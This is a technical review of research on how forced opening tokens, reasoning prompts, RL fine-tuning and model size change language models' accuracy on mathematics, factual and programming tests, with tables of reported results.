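Setting only the first two tokens of a response can have the same effect as a prompt. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed these tokens and let the base model write the rest. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to use and sampled 16 responses with each opening to 30 training problems. They kept the opening whose responses most often agreed on a final answer, so the search did not need the correct answers.

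For OLMo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it chose "Alright" and a comma. The table compares pass@1 for the base model, the base model with the forced opening (the cue), and a version trained with RL:

| Test | OLMo-3-7B | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
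| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

On MATH-500, the cue raised both models' scores as much as RL did. On AIME 2024, it produced about half of RL's gain for OLMo and the full gain for Qwen. It lowered Qwen's score on programming.

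The mixture formula from the previous section explains most of OLMo's improvement. Without a cue, 29% of its responses to MATH-500 began with a blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a single line break, often followed by "Answer" or "Problem", and only 24.8% of those were correct. The remaining 15% were correct 45.6% of the time. Weighting each group by its share gives an overall accuracy of 41.5%. If every response began with a blank line and the success rate for such responses stayed the same, accuracy would be 71.6%, not far below the 77.9% that the model reached with the full cue.

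On the 340 problems that had responses both with and without a blank line, the responses with one were correct 47 points more often, so the difference does not arise simply because the model used the blank line on easier problems. The cue also lengthened the average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Ten openings that included randomly chosen tokens also made responses longer, but none scored above 47.1%, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

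The cue mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. OLMo's pass@16 on MATH-500 rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%, while its pass@1 rose by 36 points. On harder problems, the cue sometimes also increased the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. For example, Qwen's pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 37.9% to 61.5%.

### Why "Okay" makes a model reason

The two tokens contain no instruction to reason. Wang and colleagues traced their effect to mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on selected text. In OLMo's mid-training data, "Okay" opened 83% of the reasoning examples that other models had written. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and trained the model on it again. When forced to open with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. The retrained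 model still scored 38.3% with "Okay", probably because earlier training had already taught it to associate that word with reasoning.

An instruction in the prompt can get its effect in the same way. When Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data and retrained the model, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. The retrained model scored 15% with "Think step by step". A reasoning prompt may therefore work partly because its wording appeared near worked solutions in the training data, whatever the words mean.

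This also helps explain why no single cue works for all models. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. With one prompt, the model's accuracy was 0.5%, and the best opening they tried raised it only to 2.0%. With worked examples in the prompt, every opening they tried lowered its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out solutions without help and gained only two or three points from an opening.

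### RL from a higher start

RL made the effective openings much more common. The probability that OLMo began with its cue rose from 14% to 65%, and for Qwen3-14B it rose from 4% to 58%. The base and RL-trained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens. After that, their predictions mostly matched when they were given the same preceding text.

To find out how much of the RL gain came from the opening, Wang and colleagues had one version of OLMo begin each response and another version continue it. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line. Accuracy on MATH-500 was:

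| Who wrote the opening | Base model continues | RL-trained model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | 77.7% | 75.1% |

Nearly all of the gain on this test depended on the opening. The base model did as well as the RL-trained model when it continued an opening the RL-trained model had written. When the RL-trained model continued the base model's openings, it scored only two points higher than the base model. In a separate test, the researchers edited a single weight matrix so that the base model began with the cue 95% of the time. Without any RL, this edit raised accuracy close to the level reached by forcing the cue.

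OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B were trained with GRPO for 300 steps on the MATH training problems in two ways. In ordinary runs, the model wrote the whole response. In cue-forced runs, the opening was supplied, and training affected only the text after it. Before its first update, cue-forced OLMo-3-7B was already as accurate as the ordinary run was after about 100 steps. For Qwen3-14B, the head start was equal to about 50 steps. Cue-forced training added little accuracy, and the ordinary runs gradually caught up.

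The higher start therefore saved training time but did not lead to a much higher finish. Qwen3-14B gained about 15 points in the ordinary run, from 72.2% to 86.8%, but it already scored 86.6% with the cue before any training. When only the opening changes, the slope of finish against start, as used in the first section, is close to zero, so each extra point at the start means about one point less gain. Neither the higher-finish claim nor the larger-gain claim holds in this comparison.

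By contrast, models with more pre-training usually start and finish higher. Additional pre-training changes the weights, so a higher starting rate reflects more ability. A cue raises the starting rate without adding ability, which suggests that ability, rather than the rate itself, explains much of the relation between start and finish.

A better opening could matter more when correct answers are so rare that an ordinary run might never improve, but these runs don't test that case because they all started with enough correct answers for RL to make progress. By the successful-group count, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% would cut the number of responses needed by almost 90% with groups of 16. The cue-forced runs also trained only a small set of added parameters on one set of problems. They lasted only 300 steps, so a longer run might reveal a difference in the final level.

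### When the opening is not enough

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the opening of a response accounts for less of the gain. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The trained model usually began with "Alright", so they forced the base model to do the same.

They also built a decoder, RL-Replace, that compares the base model's most likely next token with the RL-trained model's at each position, given the same text so far. If the two tokens differ, the decoder uses the RL-trained model's token. Otherwise it samples from the base model. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions.

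| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Forced "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Forced "Alright", then the base model's top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 91% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

RL-Replace also began every response with "Alright", so the later replacements added 5.2 points beyond the opening (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). The 35% figure for the opening is less certain because the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across evaluations, and forcing "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" gave only 11.6%.

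Borrowing 4% of the tokens also affected the other 96%, because the base model continued from text that included the borrowed tokens. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, nearly as long as the RL-trained model's.

The later decisions were hard to imitate with a simple rule. The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, often before checking a result, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" after certain formulas, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. In the successful RL-Replace responses they examined, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. RL seems to have taught the model when to check its work, along with many choices with no obvious connection to checking.

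Sharpening, in the narrow sense of favouring the base model's likeliest responses, did not reproduce the gain from RL either. Zhang and colleagues used a sampling method that approximates raising each response's probability to the fourth power. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement.

Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since OLMo's cue also recovered only half of the RL gain on AIME 2024, although Qwen3-14B's cue recovered all of it. The RL runs differed too. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 300 steps with a limit of 4,096 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues used a 4B model, a different problem set and a checkpoint from step 460. A cue recovers a larger share of the gain when RL has added less. "Alright" may also have been a poor choice for the smaller model,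 since Wang and colleagues' search selected "To determine" for it.

RL-Replace also kept more of the base model's range of answers. At 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Only the lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant. Randomly choosing a whole response from one of the two models, with the odds set to match RL-Replace's pass@1, solved only 61.5%. RL-Replace can therefore separate, at least in part, the RL-trained model's useful decisions from the narrowing that lowers pass@k, although it has to run both models for every token.

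### How RL makes rare reasoning common

A simple model explains why RL makes a helpful opening more common even though no one rewards the opening itself. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the parity problem, where the task is to multiply d numbers that are each 1 or −1. In the pre-training data, a fraction p_cot of the solutions are long and give the running product after each number. The rest are short and give only the final product.

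The long solutions are easy to learn, because each step multiplies two values. The short ones require the whole product at once, which neural networks are thought to need an impractical amount of training to learn when d is large. After pre-training, the model therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability p_cot. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Its starting success rate is

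p_cot + (1 − p_cot)/2 = (1 + p_cot)/2.

Now suppose that RL keeps only the correct responses and trains the model on them, as in STaR. All the long solutions survive, but only half of the short ones do. The share of long solutions in the next round is therefore

p_cot / (p_cot + (1 − p_cot)/2) = 2p_cot / (1 + p_cot).

This doubles the odds of a long solution in every round. If 1% of solutions are long at first, about 2% are long after one round, 14% after four and 39% after six.

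Accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, changes much more suddenly. A long solution starts by copying the first number, and a short guess matches that number half the time. After writing it, the model is more likely to continue than to stop only if p_cot is greater than (1 − p_cot)/2, that is, greater than 1/3. Below that threshold, the model stops early and is right half the time, while above it, the model writes the full solution and is always right. A gradual increase in the share of long solutions can therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly.

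Tsilivis and colleagues saw this jump in small transformers. With 50 numbers and a p_cot of 25%, accuracy at temperature 0 stayed near 50% during pre-training on more than ten million sequences. RL then raised it to 100% in a small number of updates, while responses grew from one step to 50.

The same calculation works when reasoning sometimes fails. If reasoned responses succeed at rate p_R and direct answers at rate p_D, each round of training on correct responses multiplies the odds of reasoning by p_R/p_D. OLMo's MATH-500 responses were correct 71.6% of the time when they began with a blank line and about 29% of the time otherwise, a ratio of roughly 2.5. At that ratio, one round would raise the share of responses that begin with a blank line from 29% to 50%, and a second would raise it to about 71%. These figures are only a rough guide to GRPO, because it also penalizes failures, but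 the direction of change should be the same.

The theory also shows that the starting success rate may be a poor predictor of what training can achieve. With no long solutions, the parity model starts at 50%, and training fails because it has nothing to amplify. With 1% long solutions, the model starts only half a point higher, at 50.5%, but can reach 100%. With 25%, it starts at 62.5% and also reaches 100%; the only difference is that it gets there sooner.

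The proof applies to a simplified linear model and a reward that checks every step, although the transformers also learned when the reward checked only the final answer. The model must also learn to write accurate long solutions before RL starts. When the researchers switched to RL too early, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming reliable. In a test with seven-digit multiplication and a p_cot of 10%, no model learned the long solutions during pre-training, and RL failed.

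The results were similar with a pre-trained language model. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K solutions, but left the reasoning in only 5% of them. Before RL, the model was less accurate than one fine-tuned with reasoning in every solution. RL quickly closed this gap and then raised accuracy further, and the model's solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The rapid early gain fits the theory, but the later improvement must have another source, probably pre-training.

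### Training under different prompts

The cue experiments change only how a response begins. A different prompt can also change the method a model uses, so RL might reinforce different behaviour. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under five prompts. These asked the model to reason, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use examples that the prompt did not contain.

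All five trained models scored higher on average than the base model with the same prompt. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, a science test and a programming test, and then the average without the programming test:

| Prompt asks for | Before RL, all tests | After RL, all tests | Before RL, without programming | After RL, without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.3 | 47.0 | 30.4 | 41.2 |
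| A plan | 37.9 | 45.6 | 28.9 | 39.7 |
| Code | 37.5 | 46.6 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| Relevant knowledge | 40.2 | 44.0 | 32.3 | 36.7 |
| Missing examples | 26.1 | 47.6 | 32.6 | 41.3 |

When all five tests are combined, the prompt with the lowest starting accuracy finished highest, and the one with the highest starting accuracy finished lowest. The rank correlation between starting and final accuracy is −0.7. This negative correlation depends on one formatting failure. With the prompt about missing examples, the untrained model scored zero on the programming test because it did not produce code that the checker could read. Without that test, the same prompt has both the highest starting accuracy and the highest final accuracy, and the correlation becomes +0.4.

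Neither correlation is strong evidence, because the experiment used only five prompts with one training run each, and one of the tests, AIME 2024, is small. On the science test, the untrained model had exactly the same score and average response length under every prompt, which suggests that the prompts did not take effect there. The starting rates were not matched, so the experiment cannot show whether one kind of reasoning responds better to RL than another. But it does show that a prompt's score before training is a poor basis for choosing which prompt to train with.

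The size of the gain again depends on the baseline. The untrained model averaged 40.6 with no added instructions, higher than with any of the five prompts. The gains range from 3.4 to 7.0 points over that score, and from 3.8 to 21.6 points over each prompt's own starting score. Half of the reward in these runs was for following the required format, so some of the improvement probably came from learning it.

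A model's gains from RL can also be tied to the prompt used in training. Wang and colleagues trained OLMo-3-32B with one prompt, and its MATH-500 score with that prompt rose from 69.8% to 89.7%. When tested with a different prompt, the model improved only from 46.0% to 54.3%. When the researchers forced its answers to start with a suitable opening under the second prompt, it scored 91.5% before RL and 92.4% after. The model had evidently learned to begin its answers well only after the training prompt.

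### RL on direct answers

RL can also improve answers that contain no written reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied GRPO to factual questions and instructed three models to give only the final answer. The models had already been through instruction tuning. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy before and after RL was:

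| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The gains on the first three sets are large. The test facts were absent from the RL training data, so RL could not have taught them to the models. It made the models better at producing facts they already had. When the models could make 256 attempts, the gap between the versions before and after RL nearly closed, as it does in sharpening.

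RL was much more likely to help on questions that the models already answered correctly in many of their attempts. Yang and colleagues looked at questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the models had answered wrongly at temperature 0 before training. If 9 to 16 of 128 sampled answers had been right, the trained models answered about 52% of the questions correctly. If at least 65 had been right, they answered about 84% correctly. When none of the 128 had been right, they still answered 6% to 13% correctly.

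For training, however, the questions with the lowest starting rates were the most useful. The researchers trained on equal-sized sets of questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Training on questions that the models never answered correctly in 128 attempts produced 83% of the gain from the full data, compared with 70% for questions answered correctly 3 to 64 times and 31% for those answered correctly at least 65 times. The average reward on the hardest set started very low but rose steadily, so the models must have produced some correct answers during training.

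This differs from the MATH experiments, in which training on problems with eight failed attempts gave the worst results, partly because of lucky guesses. The difference may arise because a direct factual answer has no steps, so a correct one cannot reinforce faulty reasoning. Very rare successes still seem to be a problem, since RL did not help on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy. A stricter checker that required an exact match also limited the gains, because it rejected correct answers with different wording. With that checker, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose only to 32.1%.

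Yang and colleagues also asked the untrained models to reason step by step. This helped on some sets, but less than RL on direct answers did. They did not apply RL to the reasoned answers, so the study does not show whether reasoned or direct answers benefit more from training.

### With and without reasoning from the same start

A fair test of that question would train the same model with and without reasoning from equal starting rates. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, come closest. They trained Qwen3-4B to estimate how soluble a molecule is from a text description of its structure. The reward was not 0 or 1 but depended on how close the model's estimates were to the measured value and how well their spread reflected its uncertainty. Accuracy is therefore the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured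 values:

| Instruction | Before RL | Tokens per response before RL | After RL | Tokens per response after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit reasoning | 0.67 | 1,072 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Reason first | 0.66 | 2,737 | 0.87 | 2,584 |

The two versions started almost level, and the one without reasoning finished slightly higher. Its typical error was also lower, at 0.73 versus 1.01. However, the paper's main results list an error of 0.87 for a model that seems to have had the same training. Park and colleagues suggest that reasoning made the model's estimates less varied, so RL had fewer alternatives to compare.

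Even in this comparison, both versions probably worked through the problem before RL, since the one without explicit reasoning still wrote about 1,000 tokens. RL trained that version to stop reasoning in writing and also improved its estimates. The result shows that a model can do without written reasoning after training on a task like this, but it does not show that direct answers are a better starting point. Estimating solubility may also depend more on recognizing patterns in molecules than on a long calculation.

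Equal starting accuracy would be much harder to arrange for multi-step arithmetic, because Llama-3.1-8B almost never got these problems right without reasoning. Giving the direct-answer run easier problems could equalize the starting rates, but the two runs would then be learning different tasks.

*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also found reasoning nearly unnecessary. The researchers used RL to train small models to read five proposed solutions to a mathematics problem and give a final answer. Models that answered immediately did only slightly worse than those allowed to reason first. The written reasoning shrank rapidly during training, and often the model just repeated the placeholder text from its instructions.

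Qi and colleagues do not report matched starting rates for the two versions, so we can't tell from the small difference in final scores which version gained more. The proposed solutions also contained most of the necessary reasoning. On MATH, the 3B model was right 79.2% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases it copied an answer from one of the five solutions.

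## How model size changes the starting rate, the benefit of reasoning and the gain

Larger models usually have a higher starting success rate. The advantage of reasoning over direct answers has grown with size in some model families and shrunk in others. The gain from RL has mostly grown with size, though the increase slows in the largest models tested.

### The 100B threshold

Early experiments suggested that only very large models benefit from a reasoning prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved examples, showing either the answers alone or the reasoning as well. On GSM8K, including the reasoning lowered accuracy for every model below 10B parameters. Accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.4% for a GPT-3 model with about 6.7B parameters, but rose from 15.6% to 46.9% for one with 175B. Wei and colleagues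 concluded that reasoning prompts help only at around 100B parameters.

The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. In the earlier five-step example, reasoning succeeded 77% of the time when each step was 95% accurate. At 80% accuracy per step it would succeed 33% of the time, and at 50%, 3% of the time, about as often as the small models succeed when they answer directly. The success rate can therefore appear to jump at a certain model size even if accuracy per step improves steadily.

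The threshold was approximate, and some models below it also improved with reasoning. Google's PaLM model with 62B parameters tripled its GSM8K score, from 9.6% to 29.9%. Even the 8B version improved, from under 3% to over 18%, when the task was to join the last letters of two words.

### What a prompt is worth in model size

A reasoning prompt can improve a model as much as making it several times larger. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training computation would match the benefit of a prompt. PaLM-62B scored 29.9% on GSM8K with a reasoning prompt, while PaLM-540B scored 17.9% without one. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times as much computation in training. The prompt therefore improved accuracy more than a ninefold increase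 in training computation did.

This figure depends on the task and the model. On letter joining, PaLM-8B with reasoning beat PaLM-540B without it, so the prompt helped more than a 67-fold increase in model size. But reasoning slightly lowered PaLM-62B's score on SVAMP, another set of word problems, and PaLM-8B's score on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller benefits in more recent models.

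The comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the model. By one estimate, reasoning makes responses up to ten times as long, and the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. PaLM-62B writing ten times as many tokens would therefore need about as much computation per answer as PaLM-540B answering directly. The prompt saves training computation but may not reduce the computation per answer.

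Using a larger model and a reasoning prompt together also raised accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with PaLM-62B answering directly, the larger model alone scored 8 points higher on GSM8K, the prompt alone added 20 points, and the two together added 47.

### How small models came to benefit

Models with 7B or 8B parameters now gain far more from reasoning than PaLM-540B did. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 after instruction tuning. In the direct condition, GSM8K answers could have at most 32 tokens, which left little room for written steps. The table sets the results beside those of Wei and colleagues:

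| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| PaLM-62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | 20.3 | 1.4 |
| PaLM-540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 68.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 53.9 | 3.1 |

PaLM-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are nearly the same size, so parameter count cannot explain the difference between them. Training on worked solutions probably explains much of it. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6B model on GSM8K. The model scored 20.6% when trained to write out the steps and 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. So a model far below the supposed threshold could benefit from reasoning after training on worked solutions. Kurtulush suggests that instruction tuning has lowered the threshold in the same way.

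A short token limit is a stricter test of how a model performs without reasoning than switching off its thinking mode. With thinking off, the 4B, 32B and 235B Qwen3 models that Lei and colleagues tested still reasoned on nearly all open-ended questions.

### Why the gap shrinks in points

The percentage-point gap between accuracy with and without reasoning, like the gain from RL, has to be small when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Even if reasoning always multiplied the odds of success by 20, it would add 16 points to a success rate of 1%, 63 points to one of 18%, and 9 points to one of 90%.

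In log-odds, the increase would be 3.0 every time. The gap between accuracy with and without reasoning grew with model size in the PaLM family, in both percentage points and log-odds. It shrank on both scales in the Qwen2.5 family, as the larger model had improved more at answering directly than at reasoning. Accuracy approaching 100% therefore doesn't fully explain the smaller gap.

Some of that improvement may have come from familiarity with the test. Kurtulush repeated the experiment on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Direct accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the 7B model and 9.5 for the 32B model. The gap in log-odds on these problems was nearly the same for both models, at 3.1 for the 7B and 3.0 for the 32B, but on MATH it fell from 3.3 for the 7B to 2.7 for the 32B. Two model sizes are too few to establish a general trend.

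Direct answers also remain much less accurate on long problems. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly answered 54% of GSM8K problems that took one to three calculations, but only 18% of those that took four to six. With reasoning, it solved over 90% in both groups.

Kurtulush reports that a reasoning prompt lowered the 7B model's programming score by 28.7 points and raised the 32B model's by 23.2. These figures are too unreliable to establish another size threshold. The paper gives the 32B model an overall score of 62.2% without reasoning, but its breakdown of the same test by difficulty implies about 16%. Without the reasoning prompt, the models could also still write 256 tokens of code, enough to work through part of a problem.

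### When a task has too many steps for a direct answer

On some tasks, making the model larger improves only the reasoned answers. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked models to follow four letters as they moved between numbered boxes. Each problem listed between 2 and 24 swaps, and the model had to give the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. The post-trained Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, scored as follows:

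| Model | Direct, 2 swaps | Direct, 4 or more swaps | Written steps, 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| 1.7B | 23.3% | 5.0% | 44.7% |
| 4B | 46.3% | 4.8% | 85.0% |
| 8B | 44.7% | 5.1% | 69.3% |
| 14B | 58.3% | 3.9% | 99.7% |

Larger models were more accurate on two swaps without written steps, but none could do four or more. With written steps, accuracy on 24 swaps rose with model size from chance to nearly perfect. The gap between accuracy with and without written steps therefore grew with size. It did not grow for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where many problems are short enough for the larger model to answer directly.

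Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences over 24 steps. A model that never corrects a mistake must get each step right about 96.7% of the time to score 45%, and about 99.3% to score 85%. The dip at 8B may be due to compression, because Xin compressed the weights of the largest models to fit them on one graphics card. The same compression lowered the 4B model's score on 24 swaps from 85.0% to 67.7%.

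Xin also checked whether the models were using the steps they wrote. When Xin replaced one step in a solution with a wrong arrangement, the 14B model almost always carried the error through to its answer, while the 0.6B model did so 18% of the time. Small models often failed because they could not follow the swaps at all. Even when a model's own steps had been correct up to that point, though, larger models followed the altered step more often. So the larger models' accuracy with written steps depended on those steps, not on a hidden calculation.

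### The largest models without written reasoning

Developers often don't publish the size of their strongest models, so researchers track them by release date. By Redwood Research's measure, the length of tasks models can do without written reasoning doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. That is roughly a four- to eightfold increase over two years, compared with about sixteenfold for software tasks with reasoning, where the length doubles every 182 days.

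Task length, unlike accuracy, has no upper limit, so the gap between reasoning and direct answers can keep widening when measured by task length even as it closes on an easy test. But the trend doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because newer models also differ in their data and training methods.

### RL on models from 0.5B to 72B

The broadest evidence on how size affects the gain from RL comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They repeated each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems. All the models received a reasoning prompt, so the study does not show how size affects RL on direct answers.

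Tan and colleagues measured the failure rate, L, which is 1 minus pass@1. During training it followed

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N),

where N is the number of parameters and X is the amount of training data or computation. E(N) sets the level of the curve for each size. The slope, k(N), measures how efficiently a model learns: each tenfold increase in X multiplies the failure rate by 10^−k. The slope depends on size according to

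k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

K_max is the limit that the slope approaches in very large models, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half that limit. For the base models, one fit to the data curves gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion parameters. The third column below applies these values:

| Model | Pass@1 after RL | Cut in failures from ten times the data | Estimated maximum gain in points |
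|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.0% | 1% | – |
| 1.5B | 11.6% | 4% | – |
| 3B | 18.2% | 6% | 7 |
| 7B | 33.8% | 11% | 19 |
| 14B | 45.0% | 16% | 25 |
| 32B | 54.0% | 20% | 33 |
| 72B | 60.7% | 24% | 31 |

Doubling the parameters nearly doubles the slope at small sizes, but raises it by only about 14% between 36B and 72B. According to the formula, each tenfold increase in data would reduce failures by no more than 27%, even for an infinitely large model.

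The last column estimates the total improvement available from RL at each size, using a second, S-shaped curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to the first 30% of each run. The slope keeps rising with size, but the gain in points peaks at 32B because larger models have fewer failures left to remove. Cutting failures by a fifth adds 18 points if the model fails 90% of the time, but 10 points if it fails half the time. The two-point drop from 32B to 72B is too small to establish a real peak, especially since the estimates use only part of the training.

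### Does the gain really level off?

The formula describes the tested models well, but its limit, K_max, is an extrapolation. At 72B the slope has reached 86% of K_max. Depending on the fitting method, estimates of N₀ range from 11.5B to 17.4B for the base models and from 17.1B to 28.3B for the instruction-tuned models. Tan and colleagues correctly predicted the 72B model's slope from the smaller models, which supports the shape of the curve up to that size but not beyond it.

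The levelling off may also come from the training problems. Tan and colleagues used the same problems for every model size and ordered them by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them. In GRPO, a problem provides no training signal about correctness when a model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. A 72B model would get more problems right on every attempt, and a 0.5B model would get more wrong on every attempt. Harder problems might therefore raise the slope for the largest models, and easier ones for the smallest. The researchers acknowledge that the fitted values depend on the problem set.

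The larger models also started with higher success rates, so the experiment, like DeepSeek's, cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the starting rate. Greater size could itself make learning more efficient, or it could mainly give the model more successes to learn from.

The larger model is not always the better choice for a fixed computing budget. In the first version of their study, which stopped at 14B, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that the larger model always did better for the same amount of computation. When the 32B and 72B models were included, the 32B model was ahead at first, because each of its training steps uses less compute and so it can take more of them. The first version's separate fits were also less regular than the later formula suggests. Among base models, the slope for data was 0.027 at 1.5B but only 0.018 at 3B.

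The benefits of size also depended on the test. Training on mathematics improved accuracy on four other mathematics sets but barely changed it on programming and science. Some larger models got worse on logic puzzles.

### Other evidence on size and RL

Tan and colleagues found the same kind of curve in four instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, from 1B to 70B parameters. They conclude that RL follows the same scaling pattern in the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, but Llama learned more slowly. With the same fitting method, its K_max was 0.091, compared with 0.133 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Llama-70B reached about 50% on the held-out problems, and Qwen2.5-72B reached about 59%.

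Morgan Stanley and Prime Intellect found a similar advantage for large models in a *Technical Report* (2025) on Q, a programming language common in finance. They gave Qwen2.5 models extra pre-training on Q code and SFT on solutions, then applied GRPO. Pass rates typically fell at 1.5B and improved at the larger sizes, most at 14B and 32B. Writing code directly was slightly more accurate than reasoning first at 14B, but reasoning was better at 32B. The test had only 136 problems, so the small difference at 14B may be due to chance.

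These results agree with DeepSeek's remark that its small base models gained little from RL. However, Bansal and colleagues compared 1B and 4B models pre-trained on the same text and found no greater gain from RL in the larger models. Pre-training on more mathematical text did increase the gain.

### Two 3B models with different training

Models of the same size can respond to RL very differently. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same GRPO training to the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen improved substantially on a range of mathematics tests, and its correct responses gradually became longer. Llama improved only slightly on most tests and got worse on GSM8K. It typically gave a final answer first and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

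Llama's decline on GSM8K may be partly due to how it was measured. The researchers put solved examples in the prompt when they tested the base models, but not when they tested the trained ones. This doesn't explain why Qwen improved so much more than Llama, since they tested both the same way.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the difference came from pre-training, so they gave Llama more of it. In the first stage, three sizes of Llama learned from 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. In the second, each learned from another 20 billion tokens in one of three mixtures, which contained short worked solutions, long ones, or both. The table shows accuracy before any RL, using the mixture with short solutions:

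| Model | Test | Original | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 7.7% | 30.9% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 30.5% | 56.0% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.1% | 71.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 4.6% | 17.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 | 7.4% | 22.4% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 20.8% | 34.4% | 38.6% |

After the extra training, the 1B model scored higher on MATH500 than the original 8B model. On GSM8K, it also beat the 29.9% that PaLM-62B had reached with a reasoning prompt in 2022. Within each column, larger models still scored higher than smaller ones with the same training. Some of the improvement may be specific to these tests, because the second stage included problems modelled on GSM8K and MATH.

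### What the extra training did for RL

The researchers then applied RL to the 1B and 3B models. The 3B Llama trained on long solutions now matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two 3B versions finished slightly behind. Since the number of parameters had not changed, size did not cause Llama's original difficulty with RL.

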